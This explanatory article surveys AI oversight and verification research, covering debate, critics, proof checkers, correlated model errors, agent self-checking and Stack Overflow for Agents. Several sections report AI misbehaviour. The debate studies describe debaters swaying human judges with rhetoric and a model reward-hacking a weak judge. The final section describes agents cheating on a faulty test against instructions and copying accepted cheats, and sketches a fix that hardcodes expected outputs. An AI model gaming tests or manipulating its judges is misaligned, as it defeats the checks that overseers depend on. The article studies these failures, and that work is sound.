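Adding more AI judges made no significant difference. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some judges received true background beliefs and some false ones. During discussion, outnumbered judges who were right gave in 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong corrected themselves 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, the corresponding figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion among copies of one model can therefore leave the whole panel agreeing on a wrong answer, even when some judges started with the right one.

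The single adviser is a weak baseline for debate because it is wrong half the time, and real AI systems are wrong less often. If a model is right 90% of the time, a person who simply believes it will be right more often than the human judges in any of these debates. Debate is worth using only if it helps people find the 10% of answers that are wrong.

### When the wrong side argues better

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how far rhetoric alone could change verdicts. Two AI debaters accused different suspects in a detective story and had to keep to the story's facts. The judges were 369 people who had not read the story, and each judged one debate. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use technical jargon, extra length or logical fallacies, or to anchor the judge's opinion early.

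These tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it accused the real culprit. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side. The researchers kept only debates in which the tactic changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so average rhetoric may have less effect. But nobody had trained these debaters to exploit human judges, and a trained debater might do much better.

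Speaking order mattered even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Those who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This fits Khan's result with quotations, but it doesn't prove that looking at the evidence made judges more accurate, since careful readers may be more likely both to cite evidence and to reach the right verdict.

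Training can make the problem worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding solutions that a weaker AI judge accepted. As training continued, the judge accepted more of the model's solutions, but fewer of them were correct. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was about 75%, compared with about 73% without the critic.

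The critic also had a word limit. In early trials without one, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The limit stopped this but sometimes left too little room for a clear explanation. A similar risk exists on X, where AI writers also learn from their judges' approval, though those judges are people.

### One critic who gives the judge something to check

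A full debate may be unnecessary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model wrote an answer, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged answers when given only the author's defence.

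The critic helped in three of five model pairings. The judges' scores, which gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, rose by 7 to 16 points, and the share of wrong answers they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

In the two pairings that did not improve, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did less of their own reasoning. In one pairing, the judge did its own derivation in 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only the author. With a critic present, this fell to 31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the two sides had said. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that an objection helps only if the judge tests it.

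Even the successful judges were only about as accurate as their critics. When the critics were wrong, they had mostly approved a bad answer rather than reported a fault that wasn't there. If the author and critic are the same model, as they were here, the judge is also likely to miss an error that neither detects.

### What turns a hard check into an easy one

The most useful help in these experiments gave judges something they could check without knowing everything the author knew. Verified quotations assured Khan's judges that a passage was in a story they had never read. A linked source can do the same for a rater on Community Notes by giving them something to check. A genuine quotation can still mislead if the next sentence reverses its meaning, so it helps to have an opponent who has read the whole text.

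A counterexample is often the best help for a judge checking a general claim. Suppose an AI states that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* from 0 upwards. A judge who tries the first ten values finds only primes. A critic then points to *n* = 40, which gives 1,681, or 41 × 41. The judge can confirm this with one multiplication, without the patience or insight needed to find that value.

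A runnable test lets people check code they cannot read. Suppose a program splits a restaurant bill equally and rounds each share to the nearest penny. A critic supplies a test that splits £100 among three people and adds up the shares. The total is £99.99, so anyone can see that a penny is missing. The judge only has to agree that the shares should add up to the bill. For more technical programs, deciding what the result should be may require an expert.

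A long argument is easier to judge if the author and the critic disagree about only one step. In First Proof, a referee refuted two inequalities in a long solution by doubling every length, and a non-expert could follow that objection without understanding the rest. But a single step can also be hard to judge. ChatGPT confused "every" starting point with "almost every" starting point, a difference of one word, and a reader needed to know the theorem to see why it mattered. The judge also has to trust that the undisputed steps are sound.

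All this help is much better at exposing wrong answers than at confirming right ones. If a critic finds no error, a judge who cannot follow the argument has only that result as evidence that the answer is right, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the critic misses the kind of error this author makes.

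## Repeated AI review of AI-written proofs: twelve rounds that missed an error

In October 2026, three researchers had an AI-written proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory open for more than fifty years. One of them had AI systems check a draft twelve times, and they reported no mistakes. A different AI checker then found a false claim in the draft.

The conjecture concerns elliptic curves, which have cubic equations. It says that the Manin constant, which compares two natural choices of scale for such a curve, is always 1 or −1. In *On The Manin Constant*, Chi, Liu and Nie (2026) describe in unusual detail how they used AI. On 3 October, one of them, who had never studied number theory, asked ChatGPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 to prove the conjecture. The systems reported success, but the researchers found that their output proved only a weaker statement. More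 prompting produced a full proof.

Zhuoni Chi then ran the twelve checks, using Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-6 Astra. After the draft passed all twelve, Shurui Liu gave it to OSVerify, a checking system he had helped develop, running on the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. OSVerify flagged the claim that a certain power series has rational coefficients for every elliptic curve over the *p*-adic numbers. Like the real numbers, the *p*-adic numbers include many irrational numbers, and a curve's equation can contain them. The conjecture is about curves whose equations have rational coefficients, which may be why the claim looked harmless.

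The false claim affected three places in the draft, and OSVerify suggested fixes. A second run, on GPT-6 Astra, found nothing else. The researchers also verified the proof themselves.

In this comparison, OSVerify used both a different procedure and a model that had not taken part in the twelve checks. Chi and colleagues do not report what GPT-5.6 Sol would have found with an ordinary prompt. Liu also co-wrote the paper that introduced OSVerify and wrote *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, which retells the case. All the published accounts therefore come from people with an interest in the system's success.

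### Proposing errors and then testing them

OSVerify separates looking for errors from deciding whether they matter. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, describe two components, a proposer and a validator. (Fan Nie, the first author, also led the UQ study and is not the Nie who worked on the Manin proof.)

The proposer first looks for errors in the whole solution. It then splits the solution into two parts, usually splits each of those again, and looks for errors in every part with the full text as context. It is meant to miss as few errors as possible, so it also raises many objections that turn out to be trivial or mistaken.

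The validator receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error. It classifies the error as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution, and repeats this 16 times for each proposed error. OSVerify rejects the solution if enough of the 16 verdicts on any one error are "serious".

One solution in the researchers' test set shows why the second task can be easier. The problem was about a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution claimed that every cut must run all the way across. But if a wide rectangle sits on top of two squares, no three rectangles share a corner, yet the cut between the squares stops at the wide rectangle. Once someone has singled out the claim, a reader can refute it with a small drawing. The experts who originally labelled the test set had marked this solution correct. Nie and colleagues re-examined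 the 42 solutions marked correct and found that five were wrong.

A model asked "Is this proof correct?" must find the weak point and judge it in one step, and taking a vote just repeats the question. Suppose a model rejects a certain wrong proof 10% of the time and a certain correct proof 15% of the time. A thousand verdicts on each would measure those rates accurately, but any threshold low enough to reject the wrong proof would also reject the correct one.

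### Tests on proofs with known answers

Nie and colleagues compared the methods using two fairly weak models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 mini, to imitate proofs that are too hard for the checker. They measured the share of wrong solutions that each method rejected while rejecting no more than 5% of correct ones. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b:

| Method | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
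|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 verdicts | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 90% | 83% | 62% |

The zeros mean that a single verdict rejected too many correct solutions to meet the limit. Increasing the number of verdicts from 16 to 64 did not help voting catch more errors. The share of wrong solutions it rejected went from 41% to 40% on the Putnam problems and stayed at 36% on First Proof. (These figures were calculated slightly differently from those in the table, so the 16-verdict results do not match exactly.) When each method could use about 128,000 tokens (pieces of text) per Putnam solution, voting rejected 41% of the wrong solutions and OSVerify rejected 86%, so OSVerify's advantage did not come just from using more computing power.

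The researchers chose each method's threshold after seeing the test results, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic. They also ran a fairer test on the Putnam problems, using 100 other correct solutions to set the thresholds. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 wrong solutions and 2 of the 50 correct ones. Voting rejected no solutions, because even a unanimous vote was not reliable enough to meet the limit.

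OSVerify's approval is still weak evidence when most submissions are wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 submitted proofs are correct, and OSVerify performs as it did on First Proof without the trained validator. It would approve 9 or 10 correct proofs and about 38 wrong ones, so about 20% of the proofs it approved would be correct, compared with 14% for voting. Experts would still have to read the approved proofs, though they would have fewer to read.

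### Mistakes in eleven preprints

For research papers, the developers used stronger models to run OSVerify. They gave it eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its field, on subjects such as distances between points in the plane. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had overlooked. The main conclusions still held after revision.

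According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, OSVerify ran on GPT-6 Astra for these reviews. One OpenAI model therefore found mistakes in another's work, so models from the same company do not always miss the same errors.

The developers do not report how they chose the eleven papers or how many false objections experts had to dismiss. Finding a mistake in every paper doesn't help a reader decide which results to trust unless the checker can identify which mistakes threaten the conclusion. The mistakes in these papers were all repairable, as in the Manin draft.

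In a more serious case in the *Notes*, Q. Tang argued in a manuscript that two ways of building a basis in algebra give the same result. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex reviewed it, and then OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

Ordinary AI reviews can also find real gaps. *Invariant Primes in Lubin-Tate Space and Hovey-Strickland at Every Height* (2026) reports a ChatGPT review of a proof that the author, not the AI, had devised. ChatGPT found a problem in a step from infinitely many pieces of data to finitely many and suggested a repair, which the author checked, rewrote and used. Neither this success nor the failure on the Manin draft gives a detection rate, because people are more likely to write about striking cases.

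### How much do twelve clean checks tell us?

If each check independently has a 30% chance of finding an error, the chance that all twelve miss it is 0.7^12, or about 1.4%.

Now suppose that 20% of errors are shared blind spots, which the checks never find. Let *b* be the share of such errors, *d* the chance that one check finds an error picked at random, and *n* the number of checks. If *d* is still 30%, each check must find the other errors at a rate of *d*/(1 − *b*), which is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%.

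An error survives all *n* checks if it is a blind spot, or if it is one of the others and every check happens to miss it. The probability is

*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*/(1 − *b*))^*n*.

For twelve checks, this gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.625^12, or about 20%.

| Number of checks | Chance of missing an error, independent checks | Chance of missing it, 20% blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 51% |
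| 5 | 17% | 28% |
| 12 | 1.4% | 20% |
| 50 | Almost 0% | 20% |

The two columns barely differ after one or two checks, so a short trial would not reveal the problem. By the twelfth check they differ by a factor of about 15. If a draft initially had a 50% chance of containing an error, and the checkers never object to correct drafts, twelve clean checks reduce that chance to 1.4% in the first case but only to 17% in the second. In the second case, a thirteenth check of the same kind would find a surviving error about 0.5% of the time, far less often than a different kind of checker with a 30% chance of finding errors in the blind spots.

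The Manin draft does not prove that the checks shared a blind spot, because twelve independent checks that each had a 5% chance of finding the error would all miss it 54% of the time. The formula sorts errors into just two groups, while real errors range from obvious to nearly invisible. But for someone deciding whether to pay for a thirteenth check, an error that this kind of checker is very unlikely to find is almost as bad as one it can never find.

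The hope that more checkers will produce a reliable verdict goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. In his jury theorem of 1785, he showed that if voters decide independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its reliability approaches certainty. Checkers who share blind spots don't meet the independence condition.

The first condition can fail too. A checker that notices an error only 30% of the time is usually wrong about a faulty proof, so adding more such checkers makes a majority vote less accurate. With twelve independent checks, the chance that at least seven flag the error is about 4%. Rejecting a proof if even one check flags it makes more sense, and the 1.4% figure assumes this rule. But the rule also makes false alarms more likely. If each check wrongly flags a correct proof 10% of the time, at least one of twelve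 will do so 72% of the time.

Nie and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried rejecting a solution if any of its 16 verdicts was negative. On the Putnam and First Proof problems, this rule rejected more than 10% of the correct solutions with both models. OSVerify uses a validator to keep the benefit of many searches without accepting every objection they produce.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

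Researchers have measured shared errors mostly on short questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on the other, at least about twice the baseline. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and two closely related Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

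More accurate models were also more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong. A panel of stronger models can still share fewer wrong answers overall. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, while two strong models are both wrong on 5% and give the same wrong answer on 80% of those. The strong pair shares a wrong answer on only 4% of questions, compared with 10% for the weak pair. But comparing the strong models' answers is less useful for finding the errors that remain, because they disagree less often when both are wrong. Some of their shared "errors" may also be correct answers marked wrong because of a faulty answer key.

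*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement on multiple-choice legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a vote doesn't show which one. Collecting different answers or objections and then testing them might recover some of the correct answers that a vote misses.

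The shared errors can't be identified from the models' confidence either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got 6 of 46 difficult science questions wrong, and they were often confident when they gave the same wrong answer. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed this kind of overlap as a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the effective number of votes is

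*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. The human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure.

The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but Kohli would have expected fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time.

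Sentence comparisons are a poor substitute for proofs. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and some of the items are ambiguous. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that a signal may look nearly worthless on average but help a great deal on a small, identifiable group of questions. For example, a checker that only looks up references would add little on most proofs, but it would have caught the paper that o3-pro invented on UQ.

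### Changing the model, the prompt or the task

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) directly tested the effect of adding a second model as a reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts under review, each with five planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, compared with 56.7% for one Claude review and one by another company's model.

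The second model may simply have been a better reviewer, because the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Different models did find somewhat different errors. Two reviews by the same model had in common 52% of the errors that either found, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by two different models.

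These results have two weaknesses as evidence about AI authors. Planted errors may differ from the mistakes a model makes itself, which are the ones it might miss. The records of the Claude reviews also lack raw output, and Song discarded one run because its origin was uncertain.

Changing the prompt had smaller effects in the same experiment. Reviewing in a new session, without the conversation that produced the work, improved Claude's score by 1.5 percentage points, which was not significant. The score combines the share of errors found with the share of objections that were right. Hiding the original request from the reviewer raised the scores of the two weaker outside models by 2 to 3 points and left GPT-5.4's almost unchanged.

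OSVerify beat voting by 22 points on First Proof using the same model with a different procedure. The size of such a gain depends on the starting procedure. When Nie and colleagues added their validator to two more sophisticated procedures on Hard2Verify, the share of wrong solutions rejected rose from 79% to 85% for the one based on debate and from 90% to 94% for the one that checks a proof in blocks.

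*VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons why a model can catch its own mistakes if the task changes. Competing answers reveal a specific disagreement that a single attempt would not. A checker can focus on a single claim, look up a source or redo a calculation that the author skipped, and follow a checklist based on earlier failures. *UQ* similarly found that a careful procedure removed most of a model's bias towards its own answers.

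### Agents that test their own work

AI agents that write software can run it as well as read it, which should make self-checking easier. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, tested ten agents on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. In one task, an agent had to write a script that waits until a database is ready. The agent tested its first version on a realistic database address, got an error because the script treated part of the address as the database's name, and rewrote the script.

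To find out how often such checks were right, the researchers used AI judges to identify when each agent first had a complete solution. They then recreated that state on a fresh system and ran the official test, which let them compare the agent's opinion of its solution with the true result.

| Question | Average for the ten agents |
|---|---|
| How often did agents check a complete solution? | 99.5% |
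| What share of wrong solutions did they recognise as wrong? | 61.4% |
| When they reported an error, how often was the solution wrong? | 92.7% |
| When they found no error, how often was the solution correct? | 51.5% |
| How often did they repair an error they had found? | 49.4% |

An agent's report of an error was therefore much more trustworthy than its approval. The approvals had low precision partly because the tasks were hard, as the averages imply that only about three in ten first solutions were correct. If eight in ten had been correct, about 90% of approvals from the same checks would have been right.

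Of every 100 wrong first solutions, the agents would recognise about 61 and repair about 30. With self-checking, accuracy still rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one, and by at least 14.6 points for every agent. Agents that repaired a larger share of the errors they found had much higher final scores, though stronger agents are probably better at both writing and repairing solutions.

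Models can also learn to check themselves better. Luo and colleagues had a smaller model write a solution and a stronger model test and repair it. They then trained the smaller model on the stronger one's part of the successful attempts. For three Qwen3.5 models, this raised the share of tasks solved by 10 to 17 percentage points. Training on complete solutions by the stronger model helped less, probably because the smaller model then learned to check work unlike its own. The method needs an official test to tell which repairs worked, and there is no such test for a new mathematical proof in ordinary prose.

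## Stack Overflow for Agents: AI agents checking one another's fixes

When a coding agent works out why a program fails, it usually loses that knowledge once the session ends, and the next agent has to start again. On 10 June 2026 Stack Overflow launched a beta version of Stack Overflow for Agents, where agents publish fixes and report whether other agents' fixes worked. In its announcement, Stack Overflow argues that AI has made plausible answers easy to write, but that it is still hard to find out which ones work in real software.

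In the essay *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents* (2026), a developer describes watching the coding agent Claude Code waste fifteen minutes on an outdated way of connecting to a database through the Prisma toolkit. Someone had posted the solution on GitHub three weeks earlier.

### From search to report

On the new platform, an agent with the Prisma problem would search for an existing fix before trying anything. If it found none and solved the problem itself, it would draft a post and show it to its owner. Later agents that tried the fix would report whether it worked as written, worked with changes, or did not work, and under what conditions, such as the version of Prisma.

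| Step | Stack Overflow | Stack Overflow for Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Before writing | Users close questions that repeat earlier ones | The agent searches for an existing fix |
| Before publication | Answers appear without approval | The agent shows its owner the draft |
| After publication | Readers vote, comment and edit | Agents report results, vote and reply |
| Earning reputation | Mainly by writing posts that others like | By verifying posts |
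| Verdict | The asker may accept one answer | Reports accumulate, with no single official answer |

The platform started with three types of post. A Question describes an unsolved problem, what the agent has tried and what is still blocking it. A TIL ("today I learned") describes a fix, including the failed attempts and the underlying cause. A Blueprint is a reusable design for a kind of system, with its trade-offs and the conditions under which it fails. PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato* reports that the platform also had "playbooks" by December 2026, and that agents use TILs and Blueprints more than questions and answers.

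This preference changes who first checks a fix. On the human site, the asker has a broken program and can try an answer within minutes. A TIL has no asker because its author has already solved the problem, so until another agent meets the same fault, the only evidence for the fix is that it worked once for its author.

Blueprints are even harder to test. An agent can see immediately whether a database connection works, but a design for a payment system may run well for months and then fail on the busiest day of the year. By then, the agent that reported success has finished its session. Stack Overflow holds Blueprints to its highest quality standard because a bad one can mislead every agent that builds that kind of system.

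The announcement does not describe a way for one agent to edit another's faulty post. So if a fix works only with changes, those changes may stay in a report below it, as Jack Schmidt's correction stayed in a comment below Derek Holt's answer on MathOverflow.

### Rewarding the checker

On the human site, readers earn no reputation for testing an answer and finding that it works. Stack Overflow for Agents gives reputation for verifying posts instead of writing them. This is sensible when agents can write posts with almost no effort, since rewarding posting would encourage a flood like the one ChatGPT's users caused in December 2022.

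A report is more informative than a vote because it is supposed to mean that an agent applied the fix. According to the developer's essay, the platform's trust system gives reports more weight than votes. The company's announcement doesn't include a formula, so it is unclear how many reports of success outweigh one of failure, or whether a trusted agent's report counts for more.

Stack Overflow has explained more about the trust scores in Stack Internal, its separate product for companies. According to the Taiwanese article *Stack Overflow強化平台 助AI代理判讀企業知識可信度* (商傳媒, 2026), these scores take into account a document's source and age, the expertise behind it, whether other information supports it, and whether a person has confirmed it. An agent can use the score to decide whether to check further or ask for human help. If it asks for help, the software finds and messages a suitable expert. The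 public platform may score posts differently.

An agent's report can be wrong because, according to the essay, an agent can believe that a fix worked when it did not. In the tests of command-line agents described earlier, an agent's report of an error was much more reliable than its approval. If agents judge other agents' fixes in a similar way, one report of failure deserves more weight than one report of success.

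Some results may also go unreported. Suppose 100 agents try a fix, and it works for 60 of them. If half of the successful agents send a report but only a quarter of the unsuccessful ones do, the page shows 30 successes and 10 failures. The fix then appears to work 75% of the time instead of 60%.

A truthful report covers only what the agent tested. Code that accepts every security certificate does make the connection error disappear, so a hundred agents could truthfully report that it worked as written.

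### Owners and their agents

People register agents by signing in with their own Stack Overflow account. In Techstrong TV's *Verified Knowledge for AI Coding Agents*, Alex Lato, Stack Overflow's vice-president of product, describes the link between agent and owner as "kind of permanent". Whatever an agent posts, votes on or verifies counts towards its owner's reputation, so an owner who has spent ten years earning points has a reason to supervise the agent. But Lato says that creating an account is very quick, and somebody with a new account has little reputation to lose.

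It is less clear how much the owner has to do. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* reports that a person must review and approve posts before they are published. In its announcement, Stack Overflow also says that people approve what gets published, but the mechanism it describes is an instruction telling the agent to show the owner its draft. An agent could fail to follow that instruction and publish without approval, unless software also held back every post until the owner approved it.

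Owners can also approve drafts without reading them. An owner who wants to get back to work has little reason to study a long account of a bug the agent has already fixed. Others may be unable to judge it, since according to the announcement people can now build software just by describing what they want. Lato says moderation runs before anything becomes public. This may catch spam or private data, but a moderator would have to run a fix to know whether it works.

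One person can own many agents. Lato has about a dozen on the platform, and many of her colleagues have some too. If a dozen agents with one owner all work on the same program, their twelve reports of success provide little more evidence than one would, because the agents share library versions and settings.

Agents with different owners may still run on the same model. Any coding assistant can join the platform, but most developers choose from a few popular ones. Even different models may not be independent, since nine language models in an experiment described earlier were worth only about two independent votes. This overlap matters less when running the code settles the question. A command that does not exist fails for every agent, whatever model the agent uses. Similar models are a problem mainly when agents must choose what to test. If none of them tries an invalid certificate, none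 will discover that the code accepts it.

### A hostile reception

Many of Stack Overflow's regular users disliked the idea. When checked for the essay, the announcement on the company's discussion site had a score of −48, and all twelve answers were critical. In the most popular answer, with 70 up-votes, a user asked how the platform would make money, since agents don't look at advertisements. Another user pointed out that Stack Overflow's terms of service banned AI agents from using the platform. Others objected that the posts did not have a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse the human site's answers.

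The licence affects checking as well as fairness, because much of what is known about errors on the human site comes from researchers who analysed its free archive. If outsiders cannot copy the agents' posts and reports, they will find it harder to measure how often approved fixes are wrong. Mozilla has started a similar project, cq, which is open source. InfoQ reports that it is meant to share knowledge within one computer, within an organisation or with everyone.

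The developer's essay is more favourable to the platform than its critics are. The developer uses coding agents every day, considers the problem real and thinks judging fixes by their results is better than voting on them, but doubts that Stack Overflow can win over a community that still remembers the moderators' strike and the company's data deal with OpenAI.

Lato discussed the community's reaction on PHP Architect's podcast on 2 December 2026. In the Techstrong TV interview, she defended the platform's design mainly by saying that every agent has an identifiable owner. She did not explain how the public platform would make money or why its posts lack an open licence. The objections about licensing and income remain unanswered, which matters because the critics include people who could recognise a bad fix.

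### No figures on failed fixes

The company's announcement, Lato's interview with Techstrong TV and the press coverage include no figures on posts, verifications or failed fixes. Visitors can watch posts arrive in a live feed, but it does not show how many fixes remain untested.

EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026) reports that people eventually registered new agents at up to ten times the earlier rate, partly because of a plugin for ChatGPT. Without knowing the earlier rate, we can't tell whether this means a rise from 5 to 50 agents a day or from 500 to 5,000. Registrations also don't measure quality, because an agent can register without ever verifying a post.

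To judge the platform, outsiders would need to know what share of posts have been independently tested and how many fixes with good reports later turned out to be wrong. Until the company publishes these figures, the best evidence comes from experiments in which agents checked or copied one another's work elsewhere.

### Verifiers that accepted every altered file

In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) studied agents that configure computer networks. Each agent controls one router, a device that directs traffic, and can directly observe only that router. The researchers built EvidenceNet, a system that collects readings from all the relevant routers after a change. It marks the job complete only if the readings pass a set of fixed rules and an AI verifier approves them.

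The researchers first tested how much can be learned from an agent's record of its own actions. They replayed 45 sequences of commands, 32 of which achieved the intended result. A method given only the commands and their immediate responses could not confirm any of the 32 successes. EvidenceNet, which took new readings afterwards, classified all 45 correctly.

The system then received 27 files of readings that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, contained a substituted record or were out of date. A method that judged only the content of the readings accepted all 27. The fixed rules, which also checked where and when each reading was taken, rejected them all.

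The experiment most relevant to AI checkers used six fault-free files and 24 altered ones. Each altered file had one visible fault: an old snapshot, output from a command nobody had asked for, a reading that a later one contradicted, or a summary presented as raw output. Two AI verifiers, running on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged every file three times. The system's existing rules did not cover these faults, so only the verifiers could catch them.

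Both accepted all six sound files and all 24 altered ones. Their precision was therefore 20%, the same as approving everything without looking. A separate program with simple rules for the four faults accepted the sound files and rejected all the altered ones.

The program had an advantage because the researchers wrote it to catch these four kinds of fault, and it would miss a fifth. Both verifiers were small models from the same company, and a stronger model might do better. Still, bad luck is unlikely to explain all 24 misses. If its misses were independent, a verifier that caught just one fault in ten would miss all 24 only about 8% of the time.

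A shared store of fixes has good reason to leave routine checks to ordinary software. The platform could require each report to include the library version, the command the agent ran, and the raw output from before and after the fix. A program could then reject a report whose output came from a different version or predated the latest edit to the post. An AI moderator that judges reports by how convincing they sound might accept both. These rules would show which fix the agent had tested, but not whether the fix is safe.

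### When corrections arrive late

Reports take time to arrive, and agents keep using a bad fix in the meantime. If 20 agents an hour apply it and the first warning appears after six hours, 120 programs will already contain the fault.

A late correction can also cause new errors. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed this in a mathematical model. Each agent has a belief in the form of a number. In every round it moves towards its neighbours' beliefs, while a correction is meant to bring it back to the truth. The correction, however, depends on how wrong the agent was *δ* rounds earlier. Without the neighbours' influence or any lasting source of error, the rule is

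*e*(*t* + 1) = *e*(*t*) − *β* × *e*(*t* − *δ*),

where *e*(*t*) is the error in round *t* and *β* is the strength of the correction.

Suppose a program should wait 10 seconds for a reply, but the agents have settled on 11. Each correction subtracts the whole error from two rounds earlier, so *β* = 1 and *δ* = 2. The waiting time then goes 11, 10, 9, 8, 8, 9, 11, 13, 14. It overshoots 10 because the agents are still correcting an error that no longer exists, and the swings keep growing. If each correction subtracts only half of the old error, the swings gradually die out.

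In this simplified case, the swings die out only if *β* is below 2 sin(180°/(4*δ* + 2)). This limit is 1 for a delay of one round, about 0.62 for two and 0.15 for ten, so longer delays require weaker corrections.

The evidence from real language models is much weaker. Itkin had agents estimate numbers while a separate program corrected them. In an exploratory analysis, their errors varied more with a longer delay in five of the six models tested. A later study with 400 factual questions could not establish whether delay made the errors more or less variable, largely because the agents often declined to answer. The mathematical model also assumes that each correction is based on an accurate, if outdated, measure of the error, whereas a report on Stack Overflow for Agents may have been wrong from the start.

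The same problem could still arise there. Suppose a new release of Prisma breaks a popular fix, and its author repairs the post within an hour. Agents that copied the old text keep reporting failures for the rest of the day, so the trust score falls even though the post is now right. Other agents then choose a worse fix with a higher score. EvidenceNet avoids this kind of error by treating every reading as out of date after any change to the network. A store of fixes could do the same whenever somebody edits a post or releases a new version of the library, but it would discard many reports that still apply. Showing the version beside each report would be a reasonable compromise.

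### Cheating that spreads between agents

A fix can also pass its test for the wrong reason. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid varied what each agent could see of other agents' work.

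| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A shared record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted until an audit reversed the decision | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but accepted cheats had a large effect. Agents that rarely cheated alone nearly always did so after seeing a cheat accepted. Vaid's explanation is that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission. The record also shows them a method that gets past the test, which would explain why many copied a cheat even when it had been rejected.

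The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so it caught bad work far more reliably than the verifiers in the network study. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat, because the cheats stayed in the record even after the reviewer caught them.

On Stack Overflow for Agents, a report that a fix "worked as written" might have the same effect as Vaid's "accepted" label. An agent could make a failing test pass by having the program return the expected answer for that one input. The next agent could then try the trick, see the test pass and report success. In one of Vaid's experiments, every cheating agent wrote its own code, so a search for identical text might not find copies of the trick.

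Reporting that a fix "did not work" may not be enough if the code remains visible, because agents that imitate what they see may still copy it. For such readers, hiding deleted answers, as the human Stack Overflow does, may be an advantage. A store of fixes could hide the failed code and keep the warning.

Early warnings greatly reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after a warning from one honest agent and 2 after warnings from two. But once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. This suggests that a platform should show the first credible objection prominently, before favourable reports build up.

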